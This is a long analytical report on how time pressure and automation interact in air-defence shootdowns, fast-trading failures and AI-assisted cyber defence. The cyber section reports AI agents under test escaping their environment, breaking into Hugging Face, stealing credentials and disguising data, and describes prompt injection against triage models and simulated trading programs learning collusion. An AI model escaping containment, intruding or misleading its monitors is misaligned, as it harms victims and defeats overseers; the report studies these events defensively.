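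Human approval did not prevent every Patriot mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. They cite a researcher's view that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The crew of the Vincennes shows the opposite risk, because they misread good data and acted on their mistake. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation. That may go too far, since someone can misread a number without choosing to distrust it. Either way, telling crews to rely less on the machine would not have prevented all of these shootdowns.

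### How much was lack of time to blame?

One way to compare the effects of time pressure and faulty equipment is to imagine each crew with a few more minutes but the same faulty equipment, and then with working equipment but the same deadline. The answers in the table are judgements, because nobody can rerun the events.

| Shootdown | Time to decide | Would more time alone have helped? | What could have helped within the same time? |
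|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Perhaps, if someone had rechecked the altitude | A display showing that the aircraft was climbing |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Probably, because its flight path was about to change | Working identification equipment and links to other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not in the public summary | Unclear | A correct label or a clearer launch order |
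| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | Perhaps, if the operator had reached the coordination centre | A correctly aligned radar or a working link |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | At most about 3 minutes | Probably, because others soon saw the mistake | Working identification equipment or a list of aircraft still flying |

Short deadlines helped make faults in equipment and information so dangerous in these shootdowns, though lack of time was not the only cause of any of them. In most cases, the crew could have caught the mistake before the deadline with better equipment or information. A crew with ten minutes can work around a broken identification system by calling the carrier, asking another unit or watching how the aircraft flies, but a crew with one minute may not have time for any other check.

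Suppose, to use invented figures, that an electronic identification check takes five seconds and a call to another unit takes two minutes. A crew with one minute to decide can run the electronic check several times if its equipment works, but can't complete any independent check if the equipment is broken. Repairing the equipment would help the second crew at least as much as an extra minute would. Broken equipment and lost communications, like a faster missile, can therefore leave a crew without enough time to check.

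Poorly trained crews can waste the time they have. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that too much happens at once in simulated battles, so "all it trains you to do is just react". The complaint fits the puzzle experiments in which people kept hurrying after the clock was removed. More time would do little for crews trained this way unless they also learned when to use it.

Official inquiries may understate the part that time played. Investigators look for faults that someone can correct or punish, so they may list poor training, broken radios and bad decisions as causes, and treat the deadline set by a missile's speed as a normal part of the job. They also investigate disasters far more often than successes. A crew that noticed a false label in time and held fire may leave no public report, so the investigated cases can't show how often short deadlines lead to mistakes.

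These cases can't show how often automation causes mistakes either. Early on 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. Press reports say that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot the aircraft down, although CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. If the press reports are right, a pilot made the same kind of mistake three times, perhaps without an automated system labelling the aircraft as hostile.

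The Defense Science Board describes a similar case in Iraq in 2003, when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fighter pilots also rely on radar and identification equipment, so both cases involved machines. To find out whether automation makes such mistakes more common, investigators would need to compare how often crews misidentify aircraft with and without it, under similar deadlines. In the F-15E case, even the basic cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM issued its statement on 2 March.

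## What happens in markets when prices move faster than anyone can check?

Fast electronic trading moves too quickly for people to judge single orders, whereas an air-defence crew with 45 seconds can at least look at the track on its screen. People overseeing the trading can only notice that something has gone wrong and try to stop it before the losses grow. In the best-documented failures they had minutes to do this, but the extra time often helped less than one might expect.

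### How a signal becomes an order

A trading program starts from a signal, such as a price change on another exchange or a phrase in a headline. A rule turns the signal into a decision to buy or sell a certain amount. The software checks the order against the firm's limits on size and price, then splits it into smaller "child" orders to limit the effect on the price. A router sends the child orders to the exchanges. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a UK bank supervisor's ruling against Citigroup, describes one splitting method, which sizes each child order by how heavily the share usually trades at that time of day.

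People authorise trades in advance by choosing the strategy and setting the limits, but there are too many trades for them to approve each one. On one morning in 2012, a faulty router at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). That is about 1,500 trades a second. A person approving one trade a second would have needed 46 days without a break.

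### Price moves too short for anyone to see

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves that ended before a person could respond. They counted a move if, in less than 1.5 seconds, the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 moves, or more than a dozen per trading day across all the shares they studied. Two of their examples, a crash and a spike, each lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

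For comparison, they say a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, they add, people need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react.

Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price moves lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in markets, with many small moves and a few very large ones. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They took these as the durations below which only machines influence prices.

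They explained the change with a model of N traders who each choose among strategies based on the last m price moves. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and many traders end up with the same strategy. They then buy or sell together, and the typical price swing is at least about

N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)).

In a diverse market, where strategies far outnumber traders, trades partly cancel out and the typical swing is about √N, where N is the number of traders. If fast programs look back two moves, there are only eight strategies, so many traders share the same one. With 100 traders, the typical swing in this crowded market is about 20 units, compared with 10 in the diverse market. With 1,000 traders, it is about 204, compared with 32. Adding traders therefore destabilises the crowded market much faster.

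The model fits the data, but that does not show that crowding caused the price moves. Johnson and colleagues wrote that other explanations might exist, and that testing them could require data on who made each trade. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. In at least 60% of the events they studied, a single large order caused most of the price change. Such an order can use up the best offers one after another without machines reacting to each other, and a person may have placed it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends this research to 2014 and 2021, by which time machines did almost all the trading.

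On either explanation, nobody could have stepped in while the price was moving. The explanations differ on whether the danger comes from programs reacting to one another or from large orders meeting too few offers. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a link with the financial crisis. But bank shares were unusually volatile in those years anyway, so this is weak evidence that very short price moves warn of slow collapses.

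### The Flash Crash

The evidence of machines reacting to one another is much better for 6 May 2010, when US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes and then rebounded. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, reports that buyers were already scarce when a mutual fund company started a large sale at 2:32 p.m. The company was selling 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to account for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had sold that many contracts before, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price, it took more than five hours.

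High-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but avoid holding much, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. Their selling raised the trading volume, and since the fund's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. The volume figure was accurate but a poor sign of how many people wanted to buy. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

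Slides from a study called *The Flash Crash* show that 15 high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of the volume in the three trading days before the crash, and about the same share in the four minutes when prices began to drop sharply. Their share rose to nearly half only in the last seconds, after most other buyers had gone.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices steadied and then rose.

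The pause probably worked by interrupting the loop and letting buying orders collect, since five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a market crash. Prices might also have turned without it, and a single event offers no comparison. Members of a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

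Waddell & Reed, the company that sold the contracts, disputed its part in the crash. It said in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its contracts made up about 1% of that day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. But much of the day's volume came from traders trading the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45 the company had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly two-fifths of the net selling by investors who were not just trading in and out. Yet it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, while prices were rising. The sale was therefore dangerous mainly because so few people were buying.

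In the share market, people did get time to check, but for several minutes this made matters worse. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices fell past a set limit. According to the report's executive summary, staff then had to find out whether the price data was wrong, whether exchanges might later cancel the trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could follow only some shares.

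While these firms checked their data, few buyers remained. Some orders to sell "at the market" met placeholder bids that nobody had meant to use, and shares sold for a cent. Some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share. By about 3 p.m. firms had verified their data and returned, and most prices were back to normal. Pausing to check was sensible for each firm, but it removed the buyers that everyone else needed. A missile defence crew that holds fire to check again also takes a risk, but mostly to itself and the people it defends.

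### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had far more time to respond than any missile crew. On 1 August 2012, it was running new software on its order router, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight servers. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the full order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so the program kept sending orders.

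The first signs came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent staff the first of 97 e-mails describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening at 9:30, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen lagged behind the trading and didn't show the firm's limits. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers too. The firm had traded more than 397 million shares by the time it stopped the orders, and it lost over $460 million on them, or about $10 million a minute for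 45 minutes.

In the pass-through model, Knight's staff had time for many checks, but each had a low chance of exposing the fault because the staff were looking in the wrong places. Another part of the firm's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would probably have exposed the fault almost at once.

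They could also have stopped the router before they understood what was wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system. Finding the cause of a software fault can take hours, while seeing that a router is sending far too many orders takes seconds. A firm that insists on a diagnosis before it stops anything therefore needs much more time to decide than one that doesn't.

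### False headlines

Knight's orders came from a fault that outsiders couldn't see, whereas false news misleads many traders at once, and each has reason to act before the others. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell about 1% and recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House denied the story.

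A false report on 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. Share prices had been falling over President Trump's tariffs when a report spread that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*. The story probably began with a misreading of a television interview, according to KAAL-TV's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett was asked about a pause and said only that the president would decide. Nearly two hours later, several accounts on X posted identical messages claiming that Trump was considering one.

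Michigan Public (2025), Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* and PolitiFact give the times that followed.

| New York time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:12 | Traders cheer on the exchange floor as prices rise | Michigan Public |
| About 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with over 850,000 followers and no tie to Bloomberg News, posts the claim | Michigan Public |
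| About 10:15 | A presenter on the business channel CNBC reads it out and says the channel will try to source it | Wealth Professional |
| By 10:18 | A CNBC employee wrongly believes colleagues have confirmed it and puts it in an on-screen banner | Wealth Professional |
| 10:20 | Reuters distributes the claim, citing CNBC | Wealth Professional |
| 10:33 | A CNBC correspondent reports that the White House calls it "fake news" | PolitiFact |

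By 10:20, a careful trader could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters. Reuters had relied on CNBC, and CNBC had picked the claim up from social media, so finding it in all three places gave the trader no independent evidence of what Hassett or Trump had said.

The rising price may also have misled people. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". The rally made the claim newsworthy, and the coverage gave others a reason to buy. Anyone who took the rising price as a sign that better-informed traders had confirmed the story was relying on people who had read the same posts. Checking whether the claim was plausible would not have exposed it either, because two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries.

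Traders could have good reasons to buy without believing the report. How sure they need to be depends on the harm each mistake would do, as it does when deciding whether to fire at a doubtful radar track. If buying gains 7% when the report is true and loses 7% when it is false, a trader should want a chance above 50% that it is true. But a trader who expects to sell before the denial might risk only 1%, and then any chance above 12.5% is enough, because one gain of 7% offsets seven losses of 1%. Traders who can sell first therefore need less evidence to buy, and slower investors who buy near the top bear much of the resulting loss.

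It is not clear how much of the buying came from programs that read headlines. Human traders cheered on the exchange floor, and people can also buy on a false report in a few seconds. So these two events are good evidence that prices move on news before anyone has checked it, but weaker evidence that automation is the reason.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

According to the FCA (2024), the UK's conduct regulator, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022 but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell 349 different stocks worth $444 billion. The trader did check, but the display appeared to show that the entry was correct.

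The trader then looked at a field that normally shows an order's value. Price data for that field were unavailable, so the software used −1 as the unit price instead of about $7,684, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. At two seconds each, reading them all would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The trader overrode the 646 warnings that Citigroup's system allowed people to override. The other 65 were absolute blocks, which stopped part of the order. A warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, but it showed only that the software could not calculate the figure. Citigroup's New York desk had had an absolute limit on the total for about nine years, but the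 London desk had none.

No part of the order had reached the market yet, so no outside deadline kept the trader from taking longer to read the warnings. There were so many that a proper check was impractical. Most were about single shares, while the mistake was in the size of the whole order.

Orders worth $196 billion ($189 billion in the FCA's press summary) went to a program that was to sell the shares over the rest of the day. Further controls suspended most of these orders, but the program sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, as several European indices dropped sharply. A separate team received 284 alerts within six seconds and did not pass them on. The bank's own order was causing prices to fall, but the team searched the newswires for the cause.

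The trader discovered the mistake while checking that a junior colleague had entered the client's trade correctly. The risk system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position, growing quickly, that would gain if shares fell. The system tracked the positions the desk actually held, so it did not repeat the false value on the order screen. The trader saw within seconds that something was wrong, but took several attempts to cancel the order.

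### Where AI comes in

Most of these failures involved simple programs that ran exactly as instructed. More intelligent programs would not have helped much at Citigroup or Knight, where people had entered the wrong order or installed the wrong software. The fastest trading chips can't run complex models, so language models are used for slower stages of trading, such as reading news, forecasting prices and writing code for others to run.

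Few measurements show how far this has gone. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in each year since 2020, but patents don't measure what firms use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but AI made decisions entirely without people in only 2% of the uses they reported. The survey covered all of finance, including fraud detection and customer service, and it predates the current generation of AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance.

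Simulations show what such programs might do. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let programs learn to trade by trial and error in an artificial market. The programs learned to hold back from competing, which kept profits high, without communicating or being told to. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) put language models into a simulated exchange. The models followed the strategies in their instructions and produced some familiar features of real markets, including bubbles. Neither result shows that AI has moved a real price. In real markets, traders also lose real money and change or switch off programs that perform badly.

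In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few models might take similar positions and all sell at once. It also warned that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and try to cause it. The committee presented both as possibilities, not as things it had observed.

The first fear has more support, though from outside finance. Kim and colleagues found shared mistakes among language models. If models at several firms misread a headline in the same way, their trades will push the price in the direction they all expect. A program that checks its reading against the price will then treat its error as confirmed, much as people may have done in April 2025. Firms that use different data or hold positions for different lengths of time would be less likely to move together.

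### Do fast markets correct themselves?

Defenders of fast trading reply that such failures are rare and that fast trading benefits everyone on ordinary days. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* argues that many political leaders and regulators don't fully appreciate how electronic trading benefits investors and the economy. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) measured one of these benefits by comparing shares before and after the New York Stock Exchange switched them, in stages, to automatic price updates in 2003. More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies, which made trading cheaper.

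This is good evidence about the move from human to machine trading, but it doesn't show that each further increase in speed helps. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races between the fastest firms would cut the cost of trading by 17%. We also can't learn much from ordinary days about how markets behave under stress. In the E-Mini market on 6 May 2010, offers to buy fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $58 million at the worst moment.

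Prices usually recover. More than 98% of the shares traded during the worst 20 minutes of the Flash Crash sold within 10% of their earlier price. The tariff rally reversed soon after the denial. Recovery is less dependable after very short price moves. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of these moves had fully reversed within the next 100 trades.

Someone who sells at the bottom of a crash does not recover the loss when the price rebounds. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades only if the price was at least 60% away from its earlier level. The SEC said these cancellations affected 286 securities. Suppose an investor had placed a *stop-loss order*, telling a broker to sell a $40 share automatically if the price fell below $36. The exchange would have cancelled a sale at $15, but a sale at $17, a fall of 57.5%, would have stood, and the investor would have lost $23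 on a share that was soon worth about $40 again. With a stop-loss order, a private person authorises a sale in advance, and the order takes effect whether the price fell because of bad news or because there were no buyers for a minute.

When a firm's own systems fail, the firm often bears most of the loss. Knight lost $460 million and paid a further $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). The two UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. These losses give firms a reason to build better controls, but some of the harm falls on others. Knight's orders helped to move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, and anyone who traded those stocks that morning got a better or worse price than they otherwise would have. They had no warning and no way to tell that a software fault had affected the price.

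## What happens when software, not a person, answers a cyberattack?

A company under cyberattack has days for some decisions and less than a minute for others. Suppose a clerk's laptop contacts an unfamiliar server at two in the morning and then tries the clerk's password on three other machines. Security software raises an alert. The next step is *triage*, deciding whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. If it is real, the company has to contain the attack by disconnecting the laptop, disabling the clerk's account or blocking traffic to the server. During recovery, staff wipe the laptop, change passwords, find out what the intruder took and reconnect the systems.

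| Step | What software commonly does | What people still do | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Compares activity with known attacks and normal behaviour | Write and adjust the rules | A flood of false alarms, or silence |
| Triage | Groups related alerts, collects background and increasingly writes a verdict | Approve or reject the verdict | Staff ignore a real attack or chase a false one |
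| Containment | Removes known malware, and sometimes isolates a machine or disables an account | Decide about systems the business depends on | Work stops, or the intruder stays |
| Recovery | Restores clean copies and replaces passwords in bulk | Decide what to trust and when to reconnect | The intruder returns |

For decades, antivirus programs have removed suspicious files without human approval. Some newer products go further. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can disable an account or cut off a device when it detects an attack with high confidence. More recently, language models have begun to handle part of triage, reading the alert and the surrounding logs and writing the assessment that an analyst approves.

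Some AI systems also close alerts they classify as harmless. If one of those alerts was for a real attack, no analyst gets time to decide what to do, because the assessment never reaches a person. The default is to do nothing, so the intrusion continues.

### Days to patch a flaw, minutes to stop an intruder

People who argue for faster automation often cite the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers use a software flaw after its disclosure. The claim in The Cipher Brief that the average delay fell below one day in 2026 comes from this site, but the site's own table, audited on 11 May 2026, gives an average of 2.4 days.

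Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* defines its measure as the time from a flaw's publication in the US government's database of software flaws to the first sign of an attack using it. The attack dates come from two lists of exploited flaws, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the company VulnCheck. The average covers only the flaws with a confirmed attack, about 1.5% of those published, so it doesn't show how long an ordinary flaw stays unused.

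| Year of the flaw | Flaws counted | Median delay (days) | Average delay (days) | Share exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

(The average leaves out the longest and shortest 5% of delays.)

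The delays in the latest rows look short partly because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. The longest delay the audit could record was 130 days for a flaw published on 1 January 2026, compared with more than eight years for one published in January 2018. The 2026 average is also based on only 44 flaws.

The early rows probably overstate how long attackers took. The Zero Day Clock treats the date a flaw joined CISA's list as a sign of attack, but CISA only began the list in November 2021. If attackers used a 2018 flaw within a week but CISA listed it three years later, the clock could record a three-year delay. It corrects for this by using the date on which someone published exploit code, but publishing code is not the same as attacking someone with it. An earlier description of the clock said it measured the time to the "first working exploit", which differs from both.

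Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the government database often publishes a flaw well after it was actually disclosed. Suppose a researcher announces a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March, and the database lists it on 20 March. The clock would record an attack ten days before disclosure, although defenders had nine days' notice. Jericho's own database counts 89 attacks before disclosure in 2024, while he found 320 on the clock's site. He works for a company that sells a rival database, and he admits he can't prove the bias without the clock's raw data. The audit in May doesn't settle this, because it tested whether the results follow from the clock's rules and didn't check whether the dates are right.

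The attacks are probably real. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) argues that CISA is selective enough that a flaw on its list has almost certainly been exploited. The average fell from 127 days for 2023 flaws to 53 for 2024 flaws. That drop is better evidence than the earliest or latest rows, because both lists were running by then and slow attacks have had more time to appear than in the newest rows. But the 2023 flaws still had a year longer than the 2024 flaws for late attacks to appear. Attackers are probably getting faster, but these averages can't show by how much.

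Even a perfect measure of the time available to install a patch would not show how long a company has to stop an intruder who is already inside. If a company has 2.4 days to install a patch, an hour spent reviewing it uses less than 2% of that time. An hour spent deciding whether to disconnect a laptop is about twice the average breakout time of 29 minutes. The Cipher Brief warns that having a person review AI-written patches may be too slow to keep up with attackers, but its argument is stronger for containment than for patches. When attackers find a flaw before anyone else does, there is no patch to approve, so the company depends on noticing the intruder.

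### How accurate is AI triage?

Security companies sell AI triage as a remedy for a real shortage of time. In *The Hugging Face Breach*, Prophet Security claims that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, or one every 16 to 24 minutes over eight hours. Prophet Security sells AI triage, so it has an interest in making that number look small.

As an invented example, suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real. If each analyst can check 25 alerts a shift, checking them all would take 400 analysts. An AI that judges 99% of real alerts and 99% of harmless ones correctly would pass about 110 alerts a day to people, which four or five analysts could check. About 100 of those would be false alarms, and the AI would also dismiss a real alert about once every ten days without anyone seeing it. Overall accuracy is a poor way for a buyer to judge such a system,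 because a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate. The share of real attacks the AI dismisses is a more useful measure.

Public measurements are scarce, and the most favourable come from vendors. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, was commissioned by Dropzone AI, which makes AI agents for investigating security alerts. In the study, 148 analysts investigated two alerts, and those with an AI agent were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate than those without. Two alerts can't show how an AI handles the variety of a real network, or how often analysts would accept its mistakes.

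*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, tested how well AI agents could answer questions about simulated attacks recorded in cloud logs. The best agent earned about 37% of the available marks. Models have improved so much since then that this score is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

Analysts may also use AI more cautiously than its makers intend. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical data or improve their writing, and decided for themselves whether an attack was real. But these analysts chose what to ask, and a product that displays a verdict at the top of every alert removes that choice. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before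 forming their own answer.

None of these studies measures how often security analysts approve a wrong verdict under a deadline. The experiments with puzzles, luggage and tissue samples are still the best guide, though an uncertain one. Analysts can often open the original log, as the pathologists could look at the tissue, but doing so for every alert would use up most of the time that the AI was meant to save.

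### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack shows what takes time in a response when defenders already use AI. The times below are in UTC, and 11 July was a Saturday.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a rigged dataset and gives away some of its own settings | OpenAI |
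| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights on several groups of servers | noze |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action by the agents, after staff cut their network access | noze |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which AI model was behind it | Hugging Face |
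| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI |

The agents got administrator rights less than seven hours after their first command, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents controlled machines in several groups of servers within 13 hours. The defenders shut them out about 46 hours after the first command.

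It is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone knew about the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests detection on Monday, or Sunday at the earliest, so the agents probably had most of a day, and perhaps two days, before staff recognised an attack.

Hugging Face credits its AI triage with finding the intrusion, because a language model connected signals that each looked minor. But noze reports that several security systems had produced signals during the attack, and that nothing raised their priority or combined them in time. Rob Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, says that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for alerting a person. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within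 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen reliably that weekend. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come before anyone received an assessment, rather than from a person being slow to approve a response.

Once people were involved, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's actions fell into about 6,280 groups, according to the company's timeline, which is quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). If each group had been an alert, one analyst working at Prophet Security's rate would have needed about 250 shifts. The intruders had also disguised their data. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that a search using the intruders' own encoding recovered, according to noze.

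The investigators lost some time to another automated defence. They first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies during the recovery. It did so because leftover code from OpenAI's test looked just like real malware designed to hide itself. Rebuilding a machine takes work, but unlike the investigation, it doesn't require anyone to tell which traces on the machine are genuine. The post-mortem also lists replacing passwords in bulk among the steps that worked.

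Automatic containment could have stopped the agents much earlier, for instance by isolating the first server that ran an unexpected command. But these servers process files from strangers all day, so the same rule might often have shut down legitimate work. Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its systems produce, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule would have been worthwhile.

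OpenAI's response shows that a fast alert doesn't guarantee a fast decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to the right test but advised that it did not need to stop. They had enough time and knew the cause, but misjudged its importance. On 19 July another alert arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's systems, including some that belonged to its security tools.

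### When the defence does the damage

When software contains threats faster, it also makes mistakes faster. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. The antivirus program removed or quarantined the file on many Windows XP computers, which then lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Those affected included universities, police forces and hospitals, and some hospitals in Rhode Island turned away emergency patients who weren't seriously injured. Since many of the computers could no longer go online, technicians had to repair them one at a time.

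The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger outage on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to its software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often had to be repaired by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The cause was a programming error rather than a wrong verdict about a threat. The update referred to 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one.

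Neither failure involved a language model. McAfee's is the closer parallel to AI containment, because its software classified a harmless file as dangerous and acted on it. An analyst who made the same mistake would disable one computer and probably notice, whereas an update repeats the mistake on every computer that receives it before the first complaint arrives. An AI that assesses each case separately may not fail everywhere at once, but copies of the same model could still misclassify a new Windows file in the same way.

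The threshold used earlier for firing at a doubtful radar track, F / (F + M), shows why companies still automate some containment. If disconnecting a clerk's laptop by mistake (F) costs $50 in lost work and missing an intrusion (M) costs $50,000, the software should disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%. For a hospital's medical records system, a mistaken shutdown might do as much harm as a missed intrusion, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

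This calculation treats each laptop separately. A faulty rule that disconnects 10,000 laptops at once costs at least $500,000, and probably far more because nobody can borrow a colleague's machine. The calculation also assumes that staff can easily reconnect a laptop, which was not true of the computers that McAfee's update disabled.

### False evidence

Attackers can deliberately trick automated defences into blocking legitimate users. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can keep a manager out of her account by typing wrong passwords until it locks. Similarly, an attacker who makes a supplier's traffic look hostile may get the defender's software to block the supplier.

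An attacker may also want the defender to see nothing unusual. The agents at Hugging Face sent instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites, which security software was unlikely to flag. Another method is to create so many suspicious events that the defender misses the important one. Attackers have used both methods against human analysts for years.

AI triage adds a newer weakness, called *prompt injection*. Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as file names and web requests, and a language model may treat some of that text as an instruction. The model could then describe an attack as routine maintenance, and an analyst who reads only its summary would see a clear explanation and no sign of the instruction. Having a second model read the same log does not provide an independent check, because the same text may mislead it too.

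Evidence can be false even when nobody intends to deceive. Lee describes the Hugging Face logs as full of the agents' monologues and traces that they had partly invented. The investigators could check some conclusions against evidence that didn't depend on the agents' words. According to noze, records of how much data crossed the network ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database.

Defenders can use deception too. Lee recommends planting fake accounts and passwords, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An honest employee has no reason to use a fake password, so its use is a much clearer sign of an attack than another odd log entry.

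### Striking back automatically

A defender can contain an attack knowing only that a connection is harmful, but retaliating also requires knowing who is behind the attack, which usually takes much longer to find out.

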